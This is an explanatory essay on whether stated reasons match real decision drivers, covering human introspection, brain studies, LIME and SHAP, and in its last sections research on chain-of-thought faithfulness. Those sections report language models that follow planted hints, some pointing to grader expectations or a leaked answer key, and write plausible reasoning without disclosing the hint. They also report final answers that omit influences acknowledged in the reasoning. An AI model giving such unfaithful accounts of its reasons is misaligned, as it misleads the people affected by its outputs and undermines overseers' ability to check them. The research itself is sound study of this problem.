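A correlation of 1 means the reported weights rise and fall exactly in step with the estimated ones, and 0 means there is no such relationship. Ana knows what she based her choices on, while Ben thinks he chose based on the kitchen when he really chose based on space.

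Real participants were much more like Ana. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, and 0.57 for films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Among participants who relied on more than one feature, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

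People were worse at saying how they had combined the features. Some add everything up, as in the example, while others take shortcuts such as looking only at the most important feature. Between 35% and 47% of participants described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues think some older research underestimated people's self-knowledge because it assumed everyone added everything up, whereas only 40% of their own participants did.

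Nisbett and Wilson would expect an outsider to work out the weights as accurately as the person who made the choices. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each of several hundred observers all of one participant's choices, and paying the observers according to how accurately they worked out the weights. The participants still did better, although they got no such bonus. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with the participants' 0.80, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. Observers who were closer to the participant in age, background and so on did no better than other observers, which makes it less likely that participants were relying on a general idea of what people like them want. Participants seem to have had some direct knowledge of their own decisions.

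Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated the correlation, predicting 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior academics were less accurate than their junior colleagues, with an average prediction of 0.32. Experts seem to have become more sceptical about self-knowledge than the evidence warrants, at least for choices of this kind.

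But these choices were unusually easy to report. The features were laid out in a list, participants had nothing to hide, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The comparison also covered only the nine listed features, so a renter who unknowingly favoured whichever home appeared on the right could still have reported all nine weights perfectly. The result is therefore compatible with the stockings experiment.

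Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers examined, including reasoning ability and how insightful people believed themselves to be, explained this variation. A bank therefore could not identify its more self-aware loan officers by asking them or giving them a questionnaire.

### Paying attention while deciding

People may vary because some pay more attention to their own thinking. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) draws an analogy with a well-known experiment in which people busy watching something else failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. They could have seen the gorilla if they had attended to it. Morris suggests that many of the mental steps behind a decision are likewise unconscious because people don't attend to them, and that people could learn to notice them.

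Other psychologists are more pessimistic. Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, later wrote that the mind's architecture may prevent people from directly accessing such processes, however hard they try. Morris accepts that some processing will remain inaccessible. For example, a person who judges how common murder is by how easily examples come to mind might learn to notice that she is doing this, but not how her memory retrieves the examples.

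The evidence for training is still mostly indirect. Cognitive behavioural therapists, for instance, teach patients to notice automatic thoughts they were only dimly aware of, and patients report that they can. But patients may instead be learning to tell a convincing story about themselves, and their reports cannot rule that out. Morris proposes a programme of experiments and does not claim to have shown that training works. Researchers could use the weight-estimation method to test whether people's reports match their choices more closely after training.

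If people must pay attention to how they decide in order to explain it accurately, it also matters when they are asked for their reasons. A bank that tells its officers beforehand to watch how they decide, and has them record their reasons immediately, may get more accurate explanations than one that asks the next day. Morris allows that people may be briefly aware of a mental step and then forget it, in which case even careful questioning later would be too late.

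### What an honest officer can report

People explain their decisions most reliably when they have deliberately compared options on visible features and report soon afterwards which features mattered. They are least reliable about influences they do not notice or do not recognise as influences, such as an item's position or a general dislike that affects their other judgements. A false record of what they chose can also mislead them. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people who explained a choice they had never made sounded as sure as everyone else.

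No one has measured how common each situation is in working life. Nisbett and Wilson looked for cases in which people would be wrong, and Morris and colleagues gave people a clear list and told them to pay attention. People may be "frequently mistaken" about their motives, but these experiments don't measure how often.

An officer who scores every application on income, debts and repayment history can probably tell Steve which of them counted most. He is much less reliable about whether the address made the debts look more serious. This leaves a narrower first premise, that people can often report the considerations they weighed but cannot guarantee that nothing else influenced them. Hadfield wants Steve to have that guarantee, and an officer's word is not enough to provide it.

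The narrower premise still supports outside checks on human decisions, but it is a weak basis for letting AI systems give any reason that sounds plausible. Zerilli doubted that anyone could measure how faithful people's reasons are, but Morris and colleagues have now done so for one common kind of choice, and people did well. If AI explanations have to be as faithful as people's, one that cites income when the model used postcode would fail, because it misidentifies the main factor, which most of the renters identified correctly in their own decisions.

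## What brain studies show about emotion, choice and later reasons

Morris and colleagues had to infer the renters' priorities from their choices, because nobody could watch them decide. Brain studies seem to offer a way to do that, by recording people's brain activity while they decide, before they have had a chance to make up a story about it. People who think that reasons come after decisions often cite these studies as proof.

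### What scanners and electrodes measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in the oxygen content of the blood. Active brain cells receive more oxygen-rich blood, so a scanner can show, to within a few millimetres, which regions are more active in one task than in another. But the change in blood flow lags several seconds behind the brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It times brain activity to within a few thousandths of a second but locates it only roughly.

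Neither method records feelings or reasons, so researchers have to infer them. They may argue that a region was active in earlier studies of emotion, that it is active now, and that the person must therefore be feeling an emotion. This is called reverse inference, and it works only if the region is rarely active for other reasons. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack tested it on Broca's area, which is famous for its role in language. In a database of more than 3,000 comparisons, the area was active in 19.1% of those that involved language and 8.5% of those that did not. If language was as likely as not to begin with, then:

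P(language | active) = 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69

Activity in one of the best-known brain regions therefore raises the probability from 50% to only 69%. Regions linked to emotion have the same problem. The anterior insula responds to disgust, but also to pain and hard mental work. If it became active while the loan officer read Steve's address, that would not show that the address disgusted him.

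Studies of brain damage and brain stimulation can provide stronger evidence because researchers can see how decisions change when a region stops working normally. These changes can show that the region contributes to a decision, but not what it contributes.

### Feeling in a card game and in moral dilemmas

In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues published the best-known evidence that feelings guide decisions. Ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, drew cards from four decks. Two bad decks paid $100 a card but sometimes imposed heavy losses that left players worse off overall. The other two paid $50, with smaller losses, and left players better off. Before healthy players could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they began to sweat slightly when about to draw from them, and to avoid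 them. The patients did not sweat in advance and kept drawing from the bad decks, although three of them worked out which decks were bad. Damasio's theory is that the body marks options with feelings learned from past results, and that these feelings can steer people before they know why.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this evidence in 2004. Bechara's team had asked players broad questions about what they knew and felt. Maia and McClelland instead asked healthy players detailed questions about each deck, including what they expected it to pay. Players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. When they chose well, they could nearly always give figures that were enough to guide the choice. Bechara and Damasio replied that their theory does not require the feelings to be unconscious.

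Another possible explanation for the patients' results is that they struggled to unlearn an early preference for the bad decks, which look best at first. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 to remove this early advantage, patients with similar damage played as well as healthy people.

Some patients knew which decks were bad and still chose from them, which suggests that knowledge alone does not always produce a good decision. Feelings may well supply what these patients lacked. But the healthy players who chose well could give the right reason once somebody asked precisely enough, so the game is poor evidence that people's reasons are false. The game also differs from a loan decision, because players start with no information and learn the odds from wins and losses, whereas the officer has Steve's figures in front of him. It may be closer to a doctor's unease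 about a patient before she can say which signs have worried her.

In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues studied the role of emotion in moral judgement. They ran two experiments, each scanning the brains of nine people as they judged about 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Others were less personal, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in regions linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of personal harm than to condemn it, perhaps because they had to overcome a feeling first.

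In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas that almost everyone rejected at once. It disappeared when those dilemmas were removed. Greene accepted the point but argued that other evidence still supported his theory. The scans have a separate weakness. Some of the "emotional" regions are also active when people remember events or imagine what others are thinking, and a story about pushing a man to his death prompts more of this than a story about a switch.

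Michael Koenigs and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2007 by studying six patients with ventromedial damage, twelve with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. In the hardest dilemmas, the ventromedial patients were more willing to harm one person to save several, but they judged the other cases much as everyone else did. This is better evidence that the region affects moral judgement, but it comes from very few patients. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected that many of the dilemmas did not set the greater good against a moral rule. In another study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with ventromedial damage were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, even though this left them with nothing. Emotion probably played a part in those decisions.

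Emotion probably does contribute to moral judgement, but a person's stated reason can still be true. A woman may condemn the push because she is horrified that it would kill an innocent man. If she gives that as her reason, she is right, because that is what horrified her. Similarly, the loan officer might refuse Steve because he is alarmed by Steve's debts or by his address. If his letter cites the debts, it is accurate only if they were what alarmed him. A scan that showed only that he was alarmed could not settle this. Greene and Koenigs compared people's verdicts and did not test whether their stated reasons were true.

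### Button presses before awareness

Other researchers have studied timing. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues had five students flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot move round a clock face, then report where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. An EEG showed a slow build-up of voltage, called the readiness potential, that began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, whereas the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided to move before the person was aware of the decision.

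In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a longer gap between brain activity and the decision people were aware of making. Fourteen people in a scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, and a computer program learned to predict which button from their brain activity. It could do this about seven seconds before people said they had decided, or up to ten seconds allowing for the delay in the blood's response. But the predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program may have detected a slight leaning that people could still have gone against. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could do about as well using only people's previous button presses.

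Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different account of Libet's result in the same year. Brain activity drifts up and down at random. If someone has to move at some point but has no reason to pick a particular moment, a chance rise may tip them into moving. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards, so they will always find a rise just before it. Schurger's model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. If he is right, the decision comes when the activity crosses a threshold, much closer to the time of the reported urge, and the early part of the build-up is not an unconscious decision. The model does not directly explain Soon's scans, although a slight early leaning would fit both.

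Participants in all these experiments had no reason to prefer one button or one moment, so they could not have been wrong about their reasons. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared such arbitrary choices with ones that mattered. People pressed a button to choose between two charities. In some trials, their choice could send $1,000 to the charity they preferred, and in others both charities would receive the same amount either way. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered.

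A diagnosis is also different because it takes much longer. A doctor may read a blood test, rule out two diseases and order a scan before she decides. Even if the decision was fixed in her brain half a second before she noticed it, the blood test she consciously read twenty minutes earlier could still be why she made it.

### Coming to like the chosen option

Even if a choice starts early in the brain, the person's stated reason for it could still be true. Since 1956, psychologists have used the free-choice design to look for signs of rationalisation. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. According to dissonance theory, people do this to get rid of the discomfort of giving up something good. Similarly, a manager who narrowly preferred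 one job candidate might come to think of the other as weak, and then sincerely give that weakness as the reason for the choice.

Jarcho, Berkman and Lieberman (2010), in *The neural basis of rationalization*, scanned people's brains while they made choices. When people later changed their attitudes to justify a choice, their scans during that choice had shown more activity in several regions, including the right inferior frontal gyrus and the ventral striatum, and less in the anterior insula. Jarcho and colleagues suggested that rationalisation may start quickly, at the moment of decision, and may resemble the way people calm an emotion by seeing a situation differently.

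That comparison with calming an emotion is a reverse inference, and the inferior frontal gyrus also helps people stop a movement they are about to make. Insula activity alone can't show whether someone is rationalising either. In *Neural activity predicts attitude change in cognitive dissonance* (Veen, Krug and colleagues, 2009), people lay in an uncomfortable scanner and argued that the experience was pleasant. Their attitudes changed more when the anterior insula was more active. Arguing against one's own view is a different task from choosing between two items, so both results may be right.

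### An effect that the design can produce by itself

The free-choice design can also make it look as though choosing changed someone's preferences when it didn't. Suppose a man's true liking is 7.4 out of 10 for crisps and 6.6 for chocolate, and neither ever changes. His ratings are not perfectly consistent, and the first time he gives both a 7. When he has to pick one, he will probably take the crisps because he already prefers them. If he rated both again many times, his answers would average about 7.4 and 6.6, so on average the crisps would go up by 0.4 and the chocolate would go down by 0.4.

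Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* showed that people's rankings of chosen and rejected items can move apart even when the choice comes too late to cause the change. In the study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice after the first ranking and half after the second. Among those who chose after the first ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places, which the usual analysis would have counted as strong evidence of rationalisation. Among those who chose after the second, the prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not significant.

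In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that a mathematical proof Chen and Risen gave alongside the experiment with the prints is incorrect as stated, but they were able to recover a version of it. The experiment does not depend on the proof.

Comparing hard choices with easy ones does not solve the problem. *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice paradigm* (2013), a review of the method, describes computer simulations of people whose preferences never changed. Their ratings of the two items still moved apart after hard choices and hardly at all after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. With an easy choice, the first ratings already show which item the person prefers, so the choice adds little information. According to the review, it is unclear whether the findings of Jarcho and colleagues hold, because their study used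 the conventional design. A brain region that only registered which item someone really preferred might also seem to predict a change in attitude that never happened.

Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change*, dealt with this by having people choose between some pairs only after they had rated everything twice. Ratings changed more when the choice came between the two ratings, and activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, showed much the same pattern. This is better evidence that choosing changed how much people valued the items, though the difference in ratings was significant only on a one-sided test.

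Later research has strengthened the case that choosing changes preferences, though the effect seems smaller than psychologists believed for fifty years. The 2013 review combined four studies that had corrected for the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the traditional method. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies, covering 2,191 people, and estimated the effect at 0.40. They found no sign that the result was explained by studies that found no effect and went unpublished.

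### When preferences change

An increase in a person's liking for an item can be part of the reason she chose it only if it happens while she is still deciding. In *Neural Mechanisms of Cognitive Dissonance (Revised)*, Colosio, Shestakova and colleagues (2017) analysed EEG recordings from the moment of choice in 42 people, who rated 446 snacks and chose between the snacks in up to 210 pairs. Roughly 50 milliseconds after the button press, hard choices produced a larger negative voltage over the front and centre of the head than easy ones. The signal looked much like the one that follows a mistake in a simple reaction test. Colosio and colleagues think it may be an early warning that leads people to lower their ratings of the snacks they rejected.

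The link with later ratings was weak. People with a larger signal tended to mark down rejected snacks more, but the correlation was 0.28 at one electrode, or about 8% of the variation between people. At the electrode where the signal was strongest, it was 0.21 and not significant. The calculation also used each person's uncorrected change in ratings. The 2013 review estimated from Izuma's data that uncorrected changes explain only about 28% of the differences between people in how much their preferences really changed. Colosio and colleagues included pairs in which the choice came last. The ratings of chosen and rejected snacks moved apart significantly more than in those pairs, but the drop for rejected snacks alone was not significant (p = 0.083). People also saw a reminder such as "You rejected it" when they rated each snack again, which may have exaggerated the change.

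Three of the same researchers then tried to alter the effect. In *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes*, Rybina, Colosio and colleagues (2023) passed a weak current through the scalp for 20 minutes before people made their choices, targeting the posterior medial frontal cortex, where they believed the EEG signal came from. Each person also had a sham session. In 17 people, a current meant to dampen the region made them mark down rejected snacks less, but the effect was small (0.28 standard deviations) and did not appear in a fuller statistical model. In another 19, a current meant to excite the region made no significant difference. Rybina and colleagues say they probably tested too few people. They also cite an earlier experiment in which magnetic pulses applied to the region after the choice reduced preference change, so the region may well play a part, but its exact role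 is uncertain.

In *Neurochronometry of choice-induced preference changes*, Davydova, Sheronova and colleagues (2023) found no consensus on whether preferences shift before, during or after a choice. They noted that nobody had yet applied magnetic pulses at precise moments during such choices, which could help settle the question.

A more recent study suggests that at least some of the change comes from deciding itself. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 30 people who said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, then made 210 choices between pairs in a scanner. Participants picked the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The researchers recalculated the prices by assuming that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered the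 value of the other by the same amount, about 18 cents on average. The new values predicted later choices better than the stated prices did. They also predicted how long people took to choose, and better explained activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

Some of that improvement could come from correcting inaccurate prices, as in the crisps example. But people who saw the same pair twice were more likely to make the same choice if the two occasions were close together, which suggests that their preferences did drift. Zylberberg and colleagues argue that people work out what a snack is worth to them as they deliberate, partly from whatever is on their mind. Seeing crisps might make someone notice that she wants something salty, which then affects her next choice too. If she says she picked the pretzels because she wanted salt, she may be right, even though she would not have said so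 ten minutes earlier.

These experiments therefore do not show that people give false reasons. A person who rates crisps higher after choosing them may be accurately reporting how much he likes them now. He rationalises only if he says he chose them because of this extra liking, which came after the choice. Loan officers also work with figures that stay the same however they feel about an applicant. After refusing Steve, an officer might give debts more weight than before, but Steve's debts would still be in the file, and a colleague could check what the officer had said about them earlier.

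### The interpreter in split-brain patients

Some of the most striking evidence of false reasons comes from patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated to treat severe epilepsy. The operation cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere processes the opposite side of a scene and controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere also controls speech.

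In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. He then pointed to matching pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snowy scene, which his left hemisphere had not seen. When they asked him why he chose those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does.

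Later researchers have questioned how completely the operation divides the mind. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report with either hand whether an object had appeared on either side, and roughly where, but could not compare objects across the two sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the hemispheres may still exchange some information through surviving connections, or by one hemisphere detecting what the other makes the body do. In 2020 Edward de Haan and colleagues reviewed the evidence and treated the question as open. It may be difficult to settle because there are so few patients, and they differ in their operations and in how long they have had to adapt.

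Whoever is right, P.S. was clearly confabulating, because the part of his brain that answered lacked the information it needed. But most people's hemispheres can share what they see, so his answer does not show how often others confabulate when they do have the relevant information. A doctor who diagnosed pneumonia after studying an X-ray is better placed than P.S. to explain her decision, because she saw the evidence she cites.

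He is more like the clerk in Babic and Cohen's example, who had to explain a judge's parole decision. The missing diploma was a plausible reason for the refusal, much as cleaning the chicken shed was a plausible reason for choosing the shovel, but the clerk could not know whether it had influenced the judge.

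## Whether AI systems' stated reasons match what drives their outputs

Babic and Cohen compared the clerk to explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP. If a bank runs one of these tools on Steve's refusal, it gets an account from outside the black box. If the bank uses a language model instead, the model can write its own account along with the decision. Researchers have tested both kinds of account.

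### How LIME explains one refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For a loan refusal, it would work roughly like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file.
2. Run the bank's model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give the most weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Find the simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that best matches the recorded scores.

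The best formula is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over the copies of [nearness × (model's score − formula's score)²] + penalty for complexity

The weights in that formula are the explanation. To see what they can and can't show, suppose a bank uses the following rule, with income and debts in thousands, and lends to anyone who scores at least 80:

score = income × (40 − debts) / 10

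| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 20 |
| Debts | 20 | 4 |
| Score | 60 | 72 |
| Effect of 1,000 more income | +2 | +3.6 |
| Effect of 1,000 more debt | −3 | −2 |

An extra thousand of income adds (40 − debts) / 10 points, and an extra thousand of debt subtracts income / 10 points. LIME would produce roughly these weights if its copies were close to each file. A's letter would therefore give her debts as the main reason and B's would give his income, although the bank applied the same rule to both.

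The two letters differ, but each correctly describes how the rule treats finances close to that applicant's, and each is useful. A could get the loan by paying off about 6,700 of her debts or earning 10,000 more. B could get it by earning about 2,200 more or clearing his debts entirely. Babic and Cohen nevertheless treat such differences between applicants as a sign that the explanations are insincere.

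Weights that explain the decision on one file can give the wrong result for another. A's formula would give B a score of 88 and predict that the bank would lend to him, but the rule gives him 72. Babic and Cohen describe an imaginary law school that admits students with a neural network that uses college grades and an admission test. A straight line that fits the network well for average applicants suggests that someone with a very high test score needs a grade average of only about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. LIME would fit a new line for that applicant, but she would be misled if she relied on a letter explaining a friend's result.

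Neither A's letter nor B's shows whether the bank's rule is fair. Under the rule, anyone who owes 40,000 scores zero, even with an income of 500,000. An extra thousand of debt takes ten points from someone earning 100,000 but only two from someone earning 20,000. The bank might struggle to defend either feature, but the applicants could not learn about them from their letters.

Unlike the clerk, LIME can test whether a feature matters. The clerk had only a morning's decisions to go on, so if everyone granted parole had worn a blue T-shirt, he could not have told whether the shirts mattered. LIME reruns the model on altered files. If the model ignored shirts, changing their colour would not affect the score, and LIME would give them a weight close to zero. Its weights are evidence of what affects the output, even though they don't describe how the model calculates it.

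The quality of that evidence depends on the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to chance differences between samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. The score may also change so sharply between similar files that no simple formula fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure the fit, so a bank could print that measure on the letter. However, the postcode example shows that a good fit can hide the real basis for the score.

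Developers can use LIME to catch faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

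### How SHAP divides up a score

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP calculates the difference between the applicant's score and the model's average output, called the base value, and divides that difference among the features.

For simplicity, suppose the bank compares A with one typical applicant who earns 25, owes 8 and scores 80. A scores 20 points lower. If we first change the typical applicant's income to A's, the score rises by 16, and then changing the debts lowers it by 36. If we change the debts first, the score falls by 30, and then changing the income raises it by 10. SHAP averages each effect over the possible orders, so A's income contributes +13 and her debts −33, which add up to the 20-point difference. The same calculation for B gives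 −17 for income and +9 for debts, so his small debts now count in his favour.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output among its input features that meets three conditions. The contributions add up to the output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three conditions.

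The proof doesn't determine whom the bank should compare A with. Compared with a customer who earns 60, owes 18 and scores 132, her income contributes −63 and her debts only −9. Both reports are correct, but they use different comparisons, and a bank could choose the one that gave the more convenient reason.

SHAP also has to estimate what the model would output without some of the features. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can mean running the model on data for people who could not exist, such as an 18-year-old who has spent twenty years in the same job. The model's outputs for such cases may bear little relation to its outputs for real applicants.

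### Planting a hint

A language model's chain of thought seems to be a more direct record of its reasons than LIME or SHAP can give, because the model writes it before the answer and the text can influence what comes next. Researchers often test this record by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), all seven models in a comparison correctly gave 1 as the next number in a sequence, then changed to 0 when a hint suggested it. Models with more conventional training often wrote plausible reasoning for the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint.

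In an early version of the test, researchers reordered the answer options to favour one of them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured option but never mentioned the order. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models still wrote detailed reasoning for those answers.

Later models have acknowledged what influenced their answers more often, but how much more depends on the test. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hints changed the answer to the hinted one in an average of 20% to 45% of cases, depending on the model.

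Young used two methods to decide whether a model had disclosed a hint. One was to ask another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other was to search for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and send only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and panel |
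|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The largest disagreement is over mentions of the professor's opinion. A model might mention the opinion, then claim to have reached the same answer independently. The phrase search would count that as disclosure, but a judge asking whether the answer depended on the professor might not. Similarly, a loan officer could mention an applicant's address in a letter without admitting that the address decided the case.

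By Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, the models disclosed 69.7% of the hints that had influenced them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but this does not show that the model improved. Young gives likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

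Models also acknowledged the hint more often in their chains of thought (about 87.5%) than in their final answers (28.6%), according to a rougher keyword count. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. In either case, an applicant who received only the final answer would not learn about the hint. The reasoning of some newer models is also becoming harder for people to read, which makes checks that rely on it more difficult.

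All these hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests with misleading hints may overstate how often a model mentions influences that point to the right answer. This matters for lending because an applicant's address may predict repayment quite well even when the bank should not use it.

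Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a cue in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes Arcuschin and colleagues' finding that a model may answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of those answers must be wrong, and the chain of thought that supports it can't be an accurate record of a sound comparison. A bias towards answering "Yes" would explain both answers.

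### Removing or altering the reasoning

Hints show whether a model leaves something out of its reasoning, while other tests check whether the reasoning it writes affects its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) lists four such tests: asking for the answer without any reasoning, putting mistakes into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer depends on the reasoning, inserting a mistake should change the answer, but rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning should not.

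Mehta used the first test on 100 school mathematics problems. Reasoning changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. But a model that can get the same answer without reasoning may still rely on any reasoning it writes out, just as a pupil who can multiply 12 by 15 in her head may rely on her written working when her teacher asks for it.

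The scores were also unstable. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta used five attempts at each problem instead of one. More attempts should make the average more precise, but there is no obvious reason why they should make each attempt depend more on its reasoning, so the test may have measured something else.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. Deleting a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time when it judged whether a review was positive, and Claude Opus 4.6's answer under 2% of the time on medical questions. But deletions changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six tasks. Basu and Chakraborty describe reasoning as "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy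 nor contains steps that matter.

Deleting single sentences can't show that a model's reasoning as a whole has no effect on its answer. The model Kimi-K2.5 solved about 96% of mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning and hardly any without it, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. It needed to reason, but any one sentence was rarely essential. Suppose a loan officer has three good reasons to refuse an applicant, each of them enough. Taking one away would leave the decision unchanged, but he could still honestly cite all three.

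The task made a large difference. For Claude Opus, deleting a sentence changed the answer 3% of the time when an invented review contained one clear clue, but 35% when it contained conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Basu and Chakraborty also think that reinforcement learning makes models use their reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker, because they did not know how xAI had trained Grok-4 and classified it partly by how it behaved in the tests.

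The companies that make these models have since released newer ones. The results vary so much between models and tasks that they may not hold for the newer models.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

The most direct test is to examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined the activations of five small language models at the last point before they started to reason. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored each new question by how closely its activations lined up with that direction.

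They measured success with AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" than to a random one it answers "no". If three "yes" questions score 9, 8 and 4, and three "no" questions score 6, 3 and 2, the method ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1.

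Cox and colleagues asked the models to decide whether behaviour was socially acceptable, whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed logically. The last two columns show the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning, five models | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
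|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgements | 0.993 to 0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logic | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

On social judgements, the answer was almost completely predictable before the model wrote any reasoning, and reasoning did not make Gemma more accurate. On logic, the answer was much less predictable and reasoning helped a great deal. This suggests that the models worked out at least part of the answer to a logic question as they wrote. A bank that asked a language model whether a loan applicant seemed trustworthy might be setting a task like the social judgements, while checking whether the applicant met a list of lending conditions would be more like the logic task.

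A model can settle on an answer early and still change it if someone supplies bad reasoning. Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning from examples that the models had answered correctly. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models usually did not need the reasoning to reach them. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

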